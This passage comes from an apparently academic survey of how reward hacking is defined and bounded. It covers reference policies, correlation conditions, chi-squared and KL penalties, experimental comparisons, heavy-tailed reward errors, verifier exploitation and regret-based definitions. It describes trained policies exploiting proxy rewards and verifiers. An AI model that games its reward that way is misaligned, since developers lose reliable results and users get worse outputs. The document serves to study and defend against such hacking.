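In his talk, Laidlaw justifies using the reference policy to select proxies by pointing to where proxies come from. Someone who writes a reward function by hand usually has some range of behaviour in mind, such as ordinary driving, and picks a measure that works for it. A learned reward comes from people's ratings or comparisons of outputs that some policy produced. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such learning can produce the correlation they require. If a learned reward's mean squared error over the reference policy's state-action pairs is at most $\varepsilon$ times the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

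The argument for using the reference policy as the threshold is that if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true return, the designer may be better off just using the reference policy. This standard is sensible when the reference is a model the developer already has, but it makes less sense when the reference is only a pattern of behaviour in a designer's head, which nobody can deploy.

These different arguments can support different reference policies. A company might train a reward model on answers from last year's model, then use that reward model to train a much better new model. The reward model's data came from the old model, but the company could have kept the new model without training it further.

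The difference can change whether a loss counts as reward hacking. Take a third model, T, which answers C nine times in ten and D otherwise, for a true return of 9.6. Fully optimizing the proxy would again lead to "always D", a loss of 3.6, which is more than S loses. But T gives only two answers, and the proxy ranks them in the wrong order, so the correlation under T is −1. The reward function therefore isn't a proxy relative to T, and the loss doesn't count as reward hacking. It would count if we used W to determine what counts as a proxy and T to set the threshold.

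Using separate reference policies for the correlation and the comparison seems to fit the ordinary use of "reward hacking" better. The reward model was reasonable for the answers it learned from and failed when a later model went beyond them, which most people would call reward hacking. One can still defend the original verdict, because the proxy is wrong for T from the first step of training, and a developer who compared a few of T's answers by hand would have noticed. On this view, the developer used an unsuitable reward function, and nothing was hacked. A single reference policy is also mathematically convenient, since Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on the change in true return uses the same policy for both purposes.

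*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls a proxy misspecified if the proxy-optimal policy has a lower true return than the best possible policy, so its definition doesn't need a reference policy. It does use a reference policy, but mainly to generate behaviour that people can compare with the trained policy's. Their preferences then show where the proxy needs correcting.

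### Choosing the reference, and what a shortfall means

Marklund and colleagues raise three objections to the definition. (Their summary leaves out the correlation condition, but none of the objections depends on that omission.) The first is that the reference policy is a free parameter. Whoever applies the definition picks the reference, and as W and S show, that choice can determine whether something counts as reward hacking.

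Published experiments already use different reference policies for the same environment. In one small grid environment, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered. Laidlaw and colleagues made their reference by training a policy on the true reward and then having it act at random 10 percent of the time, to leave room for improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions* uses a policy trained to water only some of the tomatoes. A policy whose true reward fell between those of the two references would be hacking by one paper's reference but not by the other's.

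The reference can also be so weak that passing the test means little. *Repairing Reward Functions* proves, under strong assumptions that include noiseless preferences, that its method resolves reward hacking relative to the reference once the trained policy stops changing. The proof holds for any reference, including the randomly initialized one used in some of the paper's experiments. With that reference, the theorem guarantees only that the trained policy is no worse than an untrained network. The evidence that the method can still train good policies from it comes from the experiments.

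Laidlaw and colleagues in effect treat each setting as having a natural reference policy: human-like driving for traffic, a standard insulin controller for patients with diabetes, and the model before RLHF for a chatbot. In practice this leaves much less freedom to choose the reference, but the definition still leaves the choice open, so a claim that a proxy is or isn't hackable is incomplete without the reference policy.

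Marklund and colleagues also object that a policy can fall below a good reference without doing any harm. Suppose users would get a true return of 3 without a model. The run that starts from S counts as reward hacking, but its result of 6 still leaves them better off than having no model. Conversely, if users would get 7 without a model, the run from W leaves them worse off, but the definition doesn't count it as hacking.

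This is a good objection to using the definition as a test for harm, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't need the definition to serve that purpose. Their threshold marks where optimization was not worth doing. A company that turns S into a model that always answers D has spent money to make its product worse, and a term for that is useful to the company even if customers still benefit.

The remaining objection is that a single threshold gives no scale. The traffic policy with a true return of −57,380 gets the same label as one with −2,281 would. A scale needs a unit as well as a zero point. *Repairing Reward Functions* reports its results on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained directly on the true reward scores 1. If we take "always C" as the policy trained on the true reward, "always D" scores 0.47 relative to W and about −2.1 relative to S. It scores −9 relative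 to T, even though its loss relative to T is only 0.9 larger than its loss relative to S. The unit shrinks as the reference gets closer to the best policy, which makes an ordinary loss look more dramatic.

Laidlaw and colleagues' theory contains a different unit, the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy. In this unit, "always D" is about 1.3 standard deviations above W and 1.0 below S. Adding a scale to the definition is therefore easy, but it is hard to find one that depends less on the reference policy than the threshold does.

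### Problems with the correlation condition

The definition should require more of a "reasonable proxy". It accepts any positive correlation, so a reward function with a correlation of 0.01 qualifies. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a learned reward model also qualifies if its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the true reward. A model that gives every answer the average true reward has an error exactly equal to that variance, so doing better than a constant guess is enough.

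Laidlaw and colleagues' method penalizes departures from the reference policy more strongly when the correlation $r$ is weaker, although the size of $r$ doesn't affect whether a proxy is hackable. This works only if the developer knows $r$, which depends on the true reward. Liu and colleagues say that $r$ can be estimated only approximately and that there is no principled way to choose a value. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control.

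The correlation pools all prompts, which causes a less obvious problem when there is more than one. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change which answers training favours, but it can change the correlation. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with the same four answers, and W is the reference. On the second prompt, every true reward is 5 lower because the question is harder, and every proxy reward happens to be 5 higher. The differences in proxy reward between answers to the same prompt are unchanged, and training still leads to "always D" on both prompts. But the correlation drops from 0.90 to −0.08, so the reward function no longer counts as a proxy.

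Shifts of this kind arise easily in practice because the standard model of people's preferences between two answers to a prompt uses only the difference between the two scores. Preference data therefore don't determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another.

The opposite mistake, accepting a bad reward model, is worse. A reward model could rank the answers to each prompt exactly backwards but correctly score all answers to an easy prompt above all answers to a hard one. If the two prompts differ by 6 points in both rewards, the correlation under W is about 0.09, so the reward model qualifies, even though training on it produces a model that always gives the useless answer A. The condition was supposed to exclude this kind of flipped sign. For single-answer tasks, subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards before computing the correlation fixes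 the problem. Tasks with many steps are harder to fix because potential shaping can also change the correlation without changing how a reward function ranks policies.

Finally, the correlation is undefined if either reward is constant over everything the reference policy does, because the formula then divides by zero. A reference that always answers C has the highest possible true return, and training on the proxy would lower that return by 4 points, the largest drop in the example. But the proxy can't qualify without a correlation, so the definition can't be used to decide whether this drop is reward hacking. The correlation is also undefined when a programming task is so hard that the starting model never passes the tests, since every attempt then gets a proxy reward of 0.

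Language models give almost every answer some small probability, so the correlation is usually defined, but it may not be informative. If a model nearly always answers C and its other answers are spread equally over A, B and D, the correlation is about 0.66, however rare those other answers are. If they are all D, the correlation is −1. Whether the proxy qualifies then depends entirely on answers the model almost never gives, and a developer who estimates the correlation from a few hundred samples may not see any of them.

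## What a reference policy makes provable

Comparing a policy with a single reference policy makes it possible to prove that, under certain conditions, training on an imperfect proxy improves true return. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a policy's proxy return is far enough above the reference policy's, and its behaviour stays close enough to the reference policy's, then its true return must also be higher. How close it must stay depends on the correlation $r$ between the proxy and true rewards.

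They measure closeness by the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. With $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the occupancy measure of the reference policy, it is

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

The divergence is zero if each policy visits every state-action pair as often as the other does. Because the divergence divides by $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, extra visits to a pair increase it more the less often the reference policy visits that pair.

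Let $G$ be a policy's gain in true return over the reference and $g$ its gain in proxy return, each in standard deviations of the reward concerned under the reference policy. For any r-correlated proxy and any policy that visits only pairs the reference policy also visits, Theorem 5.1 of their paper gives

$$G \ge \frac{g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}}{r}.$$

The term subtracted from $g$ is a penalty for moving away from the reference.

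To prove the theorem, let $Z$ and $\tilde{Z}$ be the true and proxy rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Write the proxy as $\tilde{Z} = rZ + E$, where $E$ is the part that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference policy, $E$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. Under the new policy its mean may be positive, which raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this mean is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The proxy gain is therefore at most this amount plus $r$ times the true gain, and rearranging gives the theorem.

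### The bound for "always D"

In the four-answer example, W and S both give answer D with probability 0.05, so "always D" is equally far from both. The divergence is 0.95²/0.05 = 18.05 for D plus 0.95 for the three answers that the policy never gives, or 19 in total, but the rest of the calculation differs between W and S.

| | From W | From S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation $r$ | 0.896 | 0.688 |
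| Proxy gain | 8 − 1.85 = 6.15 | 8 − 4.7 = 3.3 |
| Proxy gain in standard deviations | 6.15 / 2.15 = 2.86 | 3.3 / 1.42 = 2.33 |
| Penalty, $\sqrt{(1-r^2) \times 19}$ | 1.93 | 3.16 |
| Difference, divided by $r$ | 1.03 | −1.21 |
| Bound on the true gain | 1.03 × 2.73 = 2.8 | −1.21 × 2.78 = −3.4 |
| Actual true gain | 3.6 | −2.7 |

A developer who started from W could know, without seeing the true reward of D, that "always D" is at least 2.8 better than W. For a developer who started from S, the theorem only rules out a loss of more than 3.4. That negative bound isn't evidence of a loss, although "always D" is in fact worse than S here. Given these proxy gains, the bound is positive only if the correlation exceeds about 0.76 for W and 0.85 for S.

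The theorem is more useful as a training objective than as a test of a finished policy. Multiplying the right-hand side by $r\,\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ and dropping the term that doesn't depend on $\pi$ leaves

$$\text{maximize} \quad J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde{R}} \sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so the policy that maximizes this objective has a guaranteed gain of at least zero, which means its true return can't be lower than the reference's. With S as the reference, this policy gives B about 1 percent of the time, C 86 percent and D 13 percent. Its guaranteed gain is 0.40 and its actual gain is 0.74, for a true return of 9.44.

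With W as the reference, the same objective leads to C 23 percent of the time and D 77 percent, for a true return of 6.9. Unlike unrestricted training, training with the penalty preserves much of the difference between S and W, which is good for S but not for W.

### What the theorem leaves open

The bound requires a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour labelled with the true reward, then using the lower end of a confidence interval. If 100 labelled answers gave an estimate of 0.90, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 0.85 to 0.93. Using 0.85 for W would reduce the guaranteed gain from 2.8 to 1.8. This method is practical when people can judge individual answers reliably, but then the developer could also judge a sample of the trained model's answers.

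It may also be impossible to raise the bound above zero. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves on the reference under both rewards without visiting any new pairs, but no policy has a positive bound. In these problems, much of the variation in reward is between starting states, which no policy can influence. This can happen with many prompts of different difficulty, but not with a single prompt. With a single prompt, a policy can make each answer more or less likely in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below the average, and a small enough change of this kind always gives a positive bound.

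The guarantee is small when the correlation $r$ is weak. For any policy, the bound is at most $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. That factor is 0.63 when $r = 0.9$ and 0.05 when $r = 0.1$.

The theorem guarantees a near-optimal policy only if the reference policy was already near-optimal. If improving on the reference requires behaviour that it never shows, the divergence is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* makes the same criticism of divergence penalties in general, arguing that when both the reference and the proxy are poor, a strong penalty keeps the policy poor and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

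### Occupancy instead of action probabilities

The usual penalty in RLHF is instead the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's answer probabilities and the starting model's, where

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes: comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, and using chi-squared instead of KL.

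Comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities matters when small differences in behaviour accumulate. One test case is a simulated patient with diabetes, where the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its action probabilities, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Occupancy measures reflect this difference because they include the states the policy reaches.

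They also prove that no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee like theirs. The proof covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, with any scaling. In their construction, one state has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1. An agent that leaves this state enters a second one, where the signs are reversed, and can never return. Two other states, where the rewards agree, keep the overall correlation positive.

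In one version of the problem, the correlation is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.99, and the reference policy leaves the first state with probability 1 percent per step. A policy that leaves with probability 2 percent has a true return 0.083 lower and a proxy return 0.083 higher. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the run, is about 0.0003. If the discount factor is 0.999 and the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the loss is the same but the divergence is ten times smaller. For any weight the developer puts on the KL penalty, there is a version of the problem in which the penalty is too weak to prevent this loss. The square root of the chi-squared divergence between the state occupancies is about 0.17 in both versions, which is large enough to keep the change from improving the objective.

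For chatbots that give one answer per prompt, the two kinds of comparison coincide because the probability of the prompt is the same under both policies and cancels out of the ratio. KL also gives the same total if one treats each token as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. An agent that calls tools and receives unpredictable replies does not meet the conditions for this result.

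### Chi-squared instead of KL

The second change does matter for chatbots. Suppose a trained model gives a certain piece of gibberish as 1 percent of its answers, while the reference model would produce it once in a trillion answers. The KL divergence is only about 0.22, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself and is about 100 million, with a square root of 10,000. If the reward model gives the gibberish a very high score, a KL penalty may not be enough to remove it.

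A drawback of this steepness is that a brilliant answer the reference policy would almost never give incurs the same penalty as the gibberish. The proof treats them alike because, for behaviour this rare, the correlation under the reference policy gives almost no evidence about whether a high proxy reward is deserved.

### The experiment in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic and insulin simulators, a pandemic simulator, a small RLHF set-up and the tomato-watering gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the lockdown level and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the RLHF set-up, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

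Occupancy measures are too large to calculate directly in most of these environments, so a second network learns to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and its output provides an estimate of the ratio between the two occupancies. The training algorithm subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the proxy reward and updates the policy. The researchers ran each type of penalty at several strengths, with five random seeds for each, and reported the median true return at the best strength.

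| Environment | Reference | Proxy alone | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not run | unknown |
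| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 | over 100% |

The last column shows the best occupancy penalty's improvement over the reference policy as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward. In all five cases, training on the proxy alone ended far below the reference and the best run with a penalty ended above it, so the method succeeds in every case when the reference policy is the baseline.

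The results are less even when the standard is the policy trained on the true reward. The traffic and glucose policies come close to it, while the pandemic policy misses 79 percent of the possible improvement. But a policy trained on the true reward isn't necessarily the best one. In the gridworld, it scored 8.54, while the policy trained on the proxy with a penalty scored 9.17. RLHF has no such policy for comparison, because the researchers found that enough training could exploit the larger reward model too.

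The reference is also an awkward threshold when results are noisy. In the glucose simulator, the best run with a KL penalty on action probabilities had a median of −73,400, against −72,600 for the reference. Under a literal reading of the definition, this median counts as reward hacking, but the shortfall of 800 is only about a tenth of the standard deviation across seeds, which was 8,300.

Chi-squared beat KL in most of the comparisons, though the best pandemic result came from KL. In RLHF, the difference in median true return was small (16.94 against 16.81), but the KL runs were less reliable. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's and preferred the chi-squared models 52 to 54 percent of the time. The range for the KL models was 12 to 54 percent because one of the five seeds had exploited the proxy.

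These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true return. A real developer can't do that, and the choice matters. In the traffic environment, a coefficient of 0.00004 on the chi-squared penalty gave the best result, −1,150, while 0.00001 gave −54,350. In all four environments other than RLHF, the best chi-squared variant performed best with a penalty strength of one fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. The theorem gives that value for a correlation of 0.98. If the correlation was lower, the best runs used a weaker penalty than the guarantee requires.

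In theory, too strong a penalty should be harmless, since the policy would stay near the reference. In the glucose simulator, however, the strongest chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy gave a median of −113,300, well below the reference. An exact maximizer of the objective couldn't have done this, so the problem must come from the estimated ratios or the training. The theorem's guarantee covers only the exact optimum and doesn't extend to actual training runs.

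### A less favourable test

Opryshko and colleagues tested the objective in four gridworlds. For each of ten seeds, they took three policies: a reference policy trained in a version of the environment without the hack, a policy that hacked the proxy, and a policy trained on the true reward. They then checked whether the objective would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two at any penalty strength.

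Often no suitable penalty strength existed. With one way of turning the learned values into policies, there was a suitable strength for every seed in one environment and for no seed in the other three. With another, the share of seeds that had one ranged from 0 to 60 percent. The penalty has to be strong enough to make the hack unattractive and weak enough to let the good policy beat the reference, and these two requirements can conflict.

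The same conflict arises with S. The objective ranks "always C" above S only if $\lambda$ is below 0.6, and above "always D" only if $\lambda$ is above 0.78. But other policies are available, and at the strength the theorem prescribes, about 1.03, the optimum is a mixture that is 86 percent C, which is better than S. So the test shows that the penalty often rules out the best behaviour, but it doesn't show that the penalty fails to improve on the reference.

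The choice of reference policy probably explains part of the contrast with the earlier experiment. Both papers include a tomato-watering gridworld, but Laidlaw and colleagues' reference policy already watered tomatoes well there. A reference policy trained in a different version of the environment has to improve more to reach that level.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues keep the reference policy and the correlation but train for the worst true reward that fits them. For a given policy, that worst case has an exact formula. With $g$ for the proxy gain in standard deviations, as before, the smallest possible true gain is

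$$\sigma_R \left( r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - g^2} \right).$$

For "always D" this gives 2.73 × (0.896 × 2.86 − 0.443 × 3.29), or about 3.0, relative to W, and about −3.0 relative to S. Both values are closer to the actual gains than the earlier bounds of 2.8 and −3.4. They are also the best possible bounds, because some reward function attains each of them. The function for W gives the four answers true rewards of about −0.2, 4.6, 7.9 and 5.4. Under W, these rewards have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy as the real ones, so those three numbers alone can't rule them out.

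Liu and colleagues trained policies on this worst case and compared them with policies trained using the chi-squared occupancy penalty. They ran their own versions of the environments, so their returns differ from those in the earlier experiment.

| Environment | Reference, true return | Chi-squared penalty, true return | Worst-case training, true return | Chi-squared penalty, worst case | Worst-case training, worst case |
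| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true return in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations of the true reward, measured from the reference policy's return. Worst-case training beat the reference in all five environments. The chi-squared penalty did better on the true reward in three of them but fell below the reference in the pandemic simulator. Longer training of the network that estimates the ratios removed that shortfall, giving a true return of −11.06.

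The improvement in the worst case is large, but every figure in the last column is still negative. The reference policy would score 0 on this measure, so a developer who cared only about the worst case should have kept it. As with the chi-squared penalty, training didn't find the optimum of its objective.

Restricting the possible true rewards improves the worst case. In one variant, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with unknown, nonnegative weights. The worst case then rose above the reference, to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When they added features that the true reward uses but the proxy omits, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The second pair of figures seems more relevant, because proxies often fail by omitting a feature like the political cost of a lockdown.

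The method's results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation. In traffic, only the runs that assumed 0.3 or 0.4 beat the reference, while in the pandemic and glucose simulators only those that assumed 0.7 or more did. The runs that assumed 0.1 ended below the reference in all four environments where Liu and colleagues report them, even though assuming too low a correlation should be safe, because the worst case then covers even less favourable rewards.

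### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the trained policy extremely close to the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies that equal the true reward plus an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$, and light-tailed otherwise.

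Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. A new policy could raise the probability of rewards above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This adds at least about 10 to the proxy return, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 adds at least as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. By using higher and higher thresholds, the policy can make the proxy return as high as one likes while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the extreme rewards are errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the true return ends up no higher than the reference policy's.

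Kwa and colleagues note that applying KL to occupancy measures doesn't fix this. Chi-squared divergence does better, growing in the example from a million to 100 million as the policy's target rises. More generally, the proof technique behind Theorem 5.1 also shows that the proxy gain, in standard deviations, never exceeds $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a policy with almost no divergence has almost no proxy gain. This requires the proxy's variance to be finite. With a tail of $1/x^2$, the variance is infinite, so the correlation is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply.

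The result shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the proxy return and the divergence, which might still raise the true return. They worry more about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target, where they expect little or no gain in true return, though they support this with a toy model rather than a proof. They do prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true return without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say it probably fails in practice.

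They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but they are small and old by now.

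A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its reward is never more than 1. Even so, a KL penalty gives only limited protection. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the penalty bounds the probability of hacking only relative to the reference policy's own rate. If the reference policy exploits the verifier in 1 percent of its answers, a KL divergence of 1 allows that share to rise to about 36 percent during training. If it does so in 10 percent, the same divergence allows a rise to about 69 percent. The penalty depends only on the two models' answer probabilities, so it doesn't help a developer find out which accepted answers are wrong.

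## Comparing with the best possible policy

A guarantee relative to a reference policy is worth only as much as the reference. Regret avoids this by comparing a policy with the best one available:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', R) - J(\pi, R).$$

Normalized regret is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst true returns, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the four-answer example, the best policy always answers C, for a true return of 10, and the worst always answers A, for a true return of 0. "Always D" therefore has a regret of 4 and a normalized regret of 0.4, whether training started from W or from S.

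Normalized regret doesn't depend on the units of reward. If every true reward were a hundred times larger, the regret of "always D" would be 400, but its normalized regret would still be 0.4. The drawback is that normalized regret depends on the worst policy, even if no training run would ever produce it. Adding a fifth, dangerous answer with a true reward of −90 would lower the normalized regret of "always D" to 0.04, although D is as good as before and C is still available.

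With this baseline, a proxy is safe if every policy that is optimal for it has a normalized regret below some tolerance. The proxy in the example is safe at a tolerance of 0.5 and unsafe at 0.3. The definition must be restricted to proxy-optimal policies because high regret alone isn't a sign of hacking. W, for example, has a normalized regret of 0.76 only because it is a weak model. The definition doesn't test whether the proxy was reasonable, though. It correctly classifies the true reward with its sign flipped as maximally unsafe, but it doesn't distinguish this programming bug from a plausible proxy that failed.

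### How far a proxy is from the true reward

Ideally, one could tell whether a proxy is safe without training on it. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why the obvious methods fail. The ordinary distance between two reward functions can be tiny even when they rank all policies in opposite order, as with a very small reward and its negative. A proxy's accuracy on test data doesn't carry over to the new behaviour that optimization produces. Training on the proxy and evaluating the result takes a lot of compute, and a bad result doesn't show whether the proxy or the training is at fault.

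Their own distance first removes the differences that can't affect how a reward function ranks policies, which are potential shaping, redistribution between next states, and scale. With a single prompt, this means subtracting the average reward and dividing the resulting list by its Euclidean length. The true rewards become proportional to −5, −1, 5 and 1, and the proxy rewards to −4, −1, 1 and 4. Half the distance between the two rescaled lists is 0.38, on a scale where identical rankings give 0 and a flipped sign gives 1. Because the method adjusts each prompt separately, it avoids the problem that pooling prompts causes for the correlation condition.

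Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that this distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, up to constant factors. Their "regret" is broader than the formula above. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains that it is the largest normalized loss in true return from switching from any policy to one that the proxy favours. In the four-answer example, that loss can come arbitrarily close to 0.625, compared with 0.4 for full optimization. This gives a graded version of the hackable pair, which depends on the size of the worst reversal as well as whether one exists. But computing the distance requires the true reward, so it is mainly useful for theory and for test problems where the researchers wrote the true reward.

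### Rewards the agent can't trust

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) used regret as its standard five years before the first formal definition of reward hacking. It gives each state a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, the proxy, which a corruption function may have changed. This covers broken sensors, software bugs and tampering, as well as the CoastRunners boat, whose lagoon has a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. Regret compares the agent with an optimal policy that knows the environment, including its true reward.

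Their first theorem is that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy has. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, where the true reward of every state is 1 minus the original but the corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. Suppose that over $t$ steps its true return in the original is $G$, and that the best and worst possible returns there are $M$ and $m$. In the mirror image its return is $t - G$ and the best possible is $t - m$. Its regrets in the two environments are $M - G$ and $G - m$, which add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more.

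The four-answer example shows this once its true rewards are divided by 10. "Always D" then has a regret of 0.4. In the mirror image, where the answers are worth 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.4, its regret is 0.6. The two regrets sum to 1 for every policy, so the larger one is always at least 0.5.

Some assumption about the corruption is therefore necessary. Everitt and colleagues then limit the number of corrupt states to $q$, let the agent reach any state and stay there, and make high true rewards common. Even under these assumptions, they construct problems in which an agent that maximizes observed reward has an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. The regret is 0.99 when there are 100 such states.

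The same holds even for an agent that knows about the corruption and treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. It cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever state its prior beliefs favour. That state has the lowest true reward in some environment consistent with everything the agent has seen.

One way to avoid this problem is to give the agent better feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence against a false reading. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, the agent can learn a state's reward from other states. For example, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen what showering is worth. If the agent can observe every state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than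 $2q$ states, it can recover the true reward (by majority vote in the second case), and its average regret tends to zero.

The other way out is to optimize less. A quantilizing agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$. If high rewards are common enough, at least a share $1-\delta$ of the states qualifies, and at most $q$ of these are corrupt. The best threshold gives an average regret of at most

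$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

In a small gridworld, Everitt and colleagues placed one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, among empty tiles worth 0.1 and a few goal tiles worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged a true reward of 0.009, while a quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.765. Since staying on a goal tile earns 0.9, their regrets were about 0.89 and 0.14. With only one goal tile, the same quantilizing agent averaged 0.049. The bound would be 0.36, but it doesn't apply in this gridworld because most tiles have low rewards. The method therefore depends on good options greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, which may not be the case in a hard task.

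### Nearly optimal in every state

An average over situations can hide a rare, large loss. Suppose a model handles a thousand equally common prompts, each with the same four possible answers. It answers A to one prompt and C to the rest. It loses all 10 points on the prompt where it answers A, but its average regret is only 0.01.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use a stricter condition. Let $V_R^\pi(s)$ be the true return that policy $\pi$ earns from state $s$ onwards, and $V_R^*(s)$ the highest possible return from there. A policy is $\epsilon$-value aligned if

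$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^\pi(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The model with the thousand prompts meets this condition only if $\epsilon$ is at least 10. In the original example, "always D" meets it if $\epsilon$ is at least 4. For agents that act over many steps, the condition also covers states the policy rarely reaches, which would have almost no weight in an occupancy measure.

They wanted a short "driver's test" for this property. They assume that the agent consistently maximizes some reward function, built as a weighted sum of features that the tester also knows. The agent is then exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the tester's. In the four-answer example, three questions are enough to test whether the agent prefers C to A, to B and to D. An agent that maximizes the proxy fails the question about D. In a gridworld with an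 island, two questions were enough to verify any such agent. One tested whether it preferred reaching the goal to wandering further over land, and the other whether it preferred crossing land to entering the water.

Brown and colleagues also tried approximate tests in a driving simulator. With simulated human preferences, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 percent.

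These tests avoid the need to calculate regret, but they rely on the agent having stable preferences and reporting them truthfully. If the tester can only watch what a policy does, exact verification is impossible, because a policy that takes the right action once may take another the next time. A language model that samples its answers is much closer to this case.

### How small an error can be catastrophic

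Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how accurate a proxy must be before even unlimited optimization is safe. They model optimization as a change in the probabilities of different states of the world. An optimizer $\Omega$ takes a power $k$, a proxy $\tilde{R}$ and a starting distribution $p$ that gives every state some probability, and it returns a new distribution $\Omega_k(\tilde{R}, p)$. It must satisfy four conditions:

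- With $k = 0$, the distribution stays as it was.
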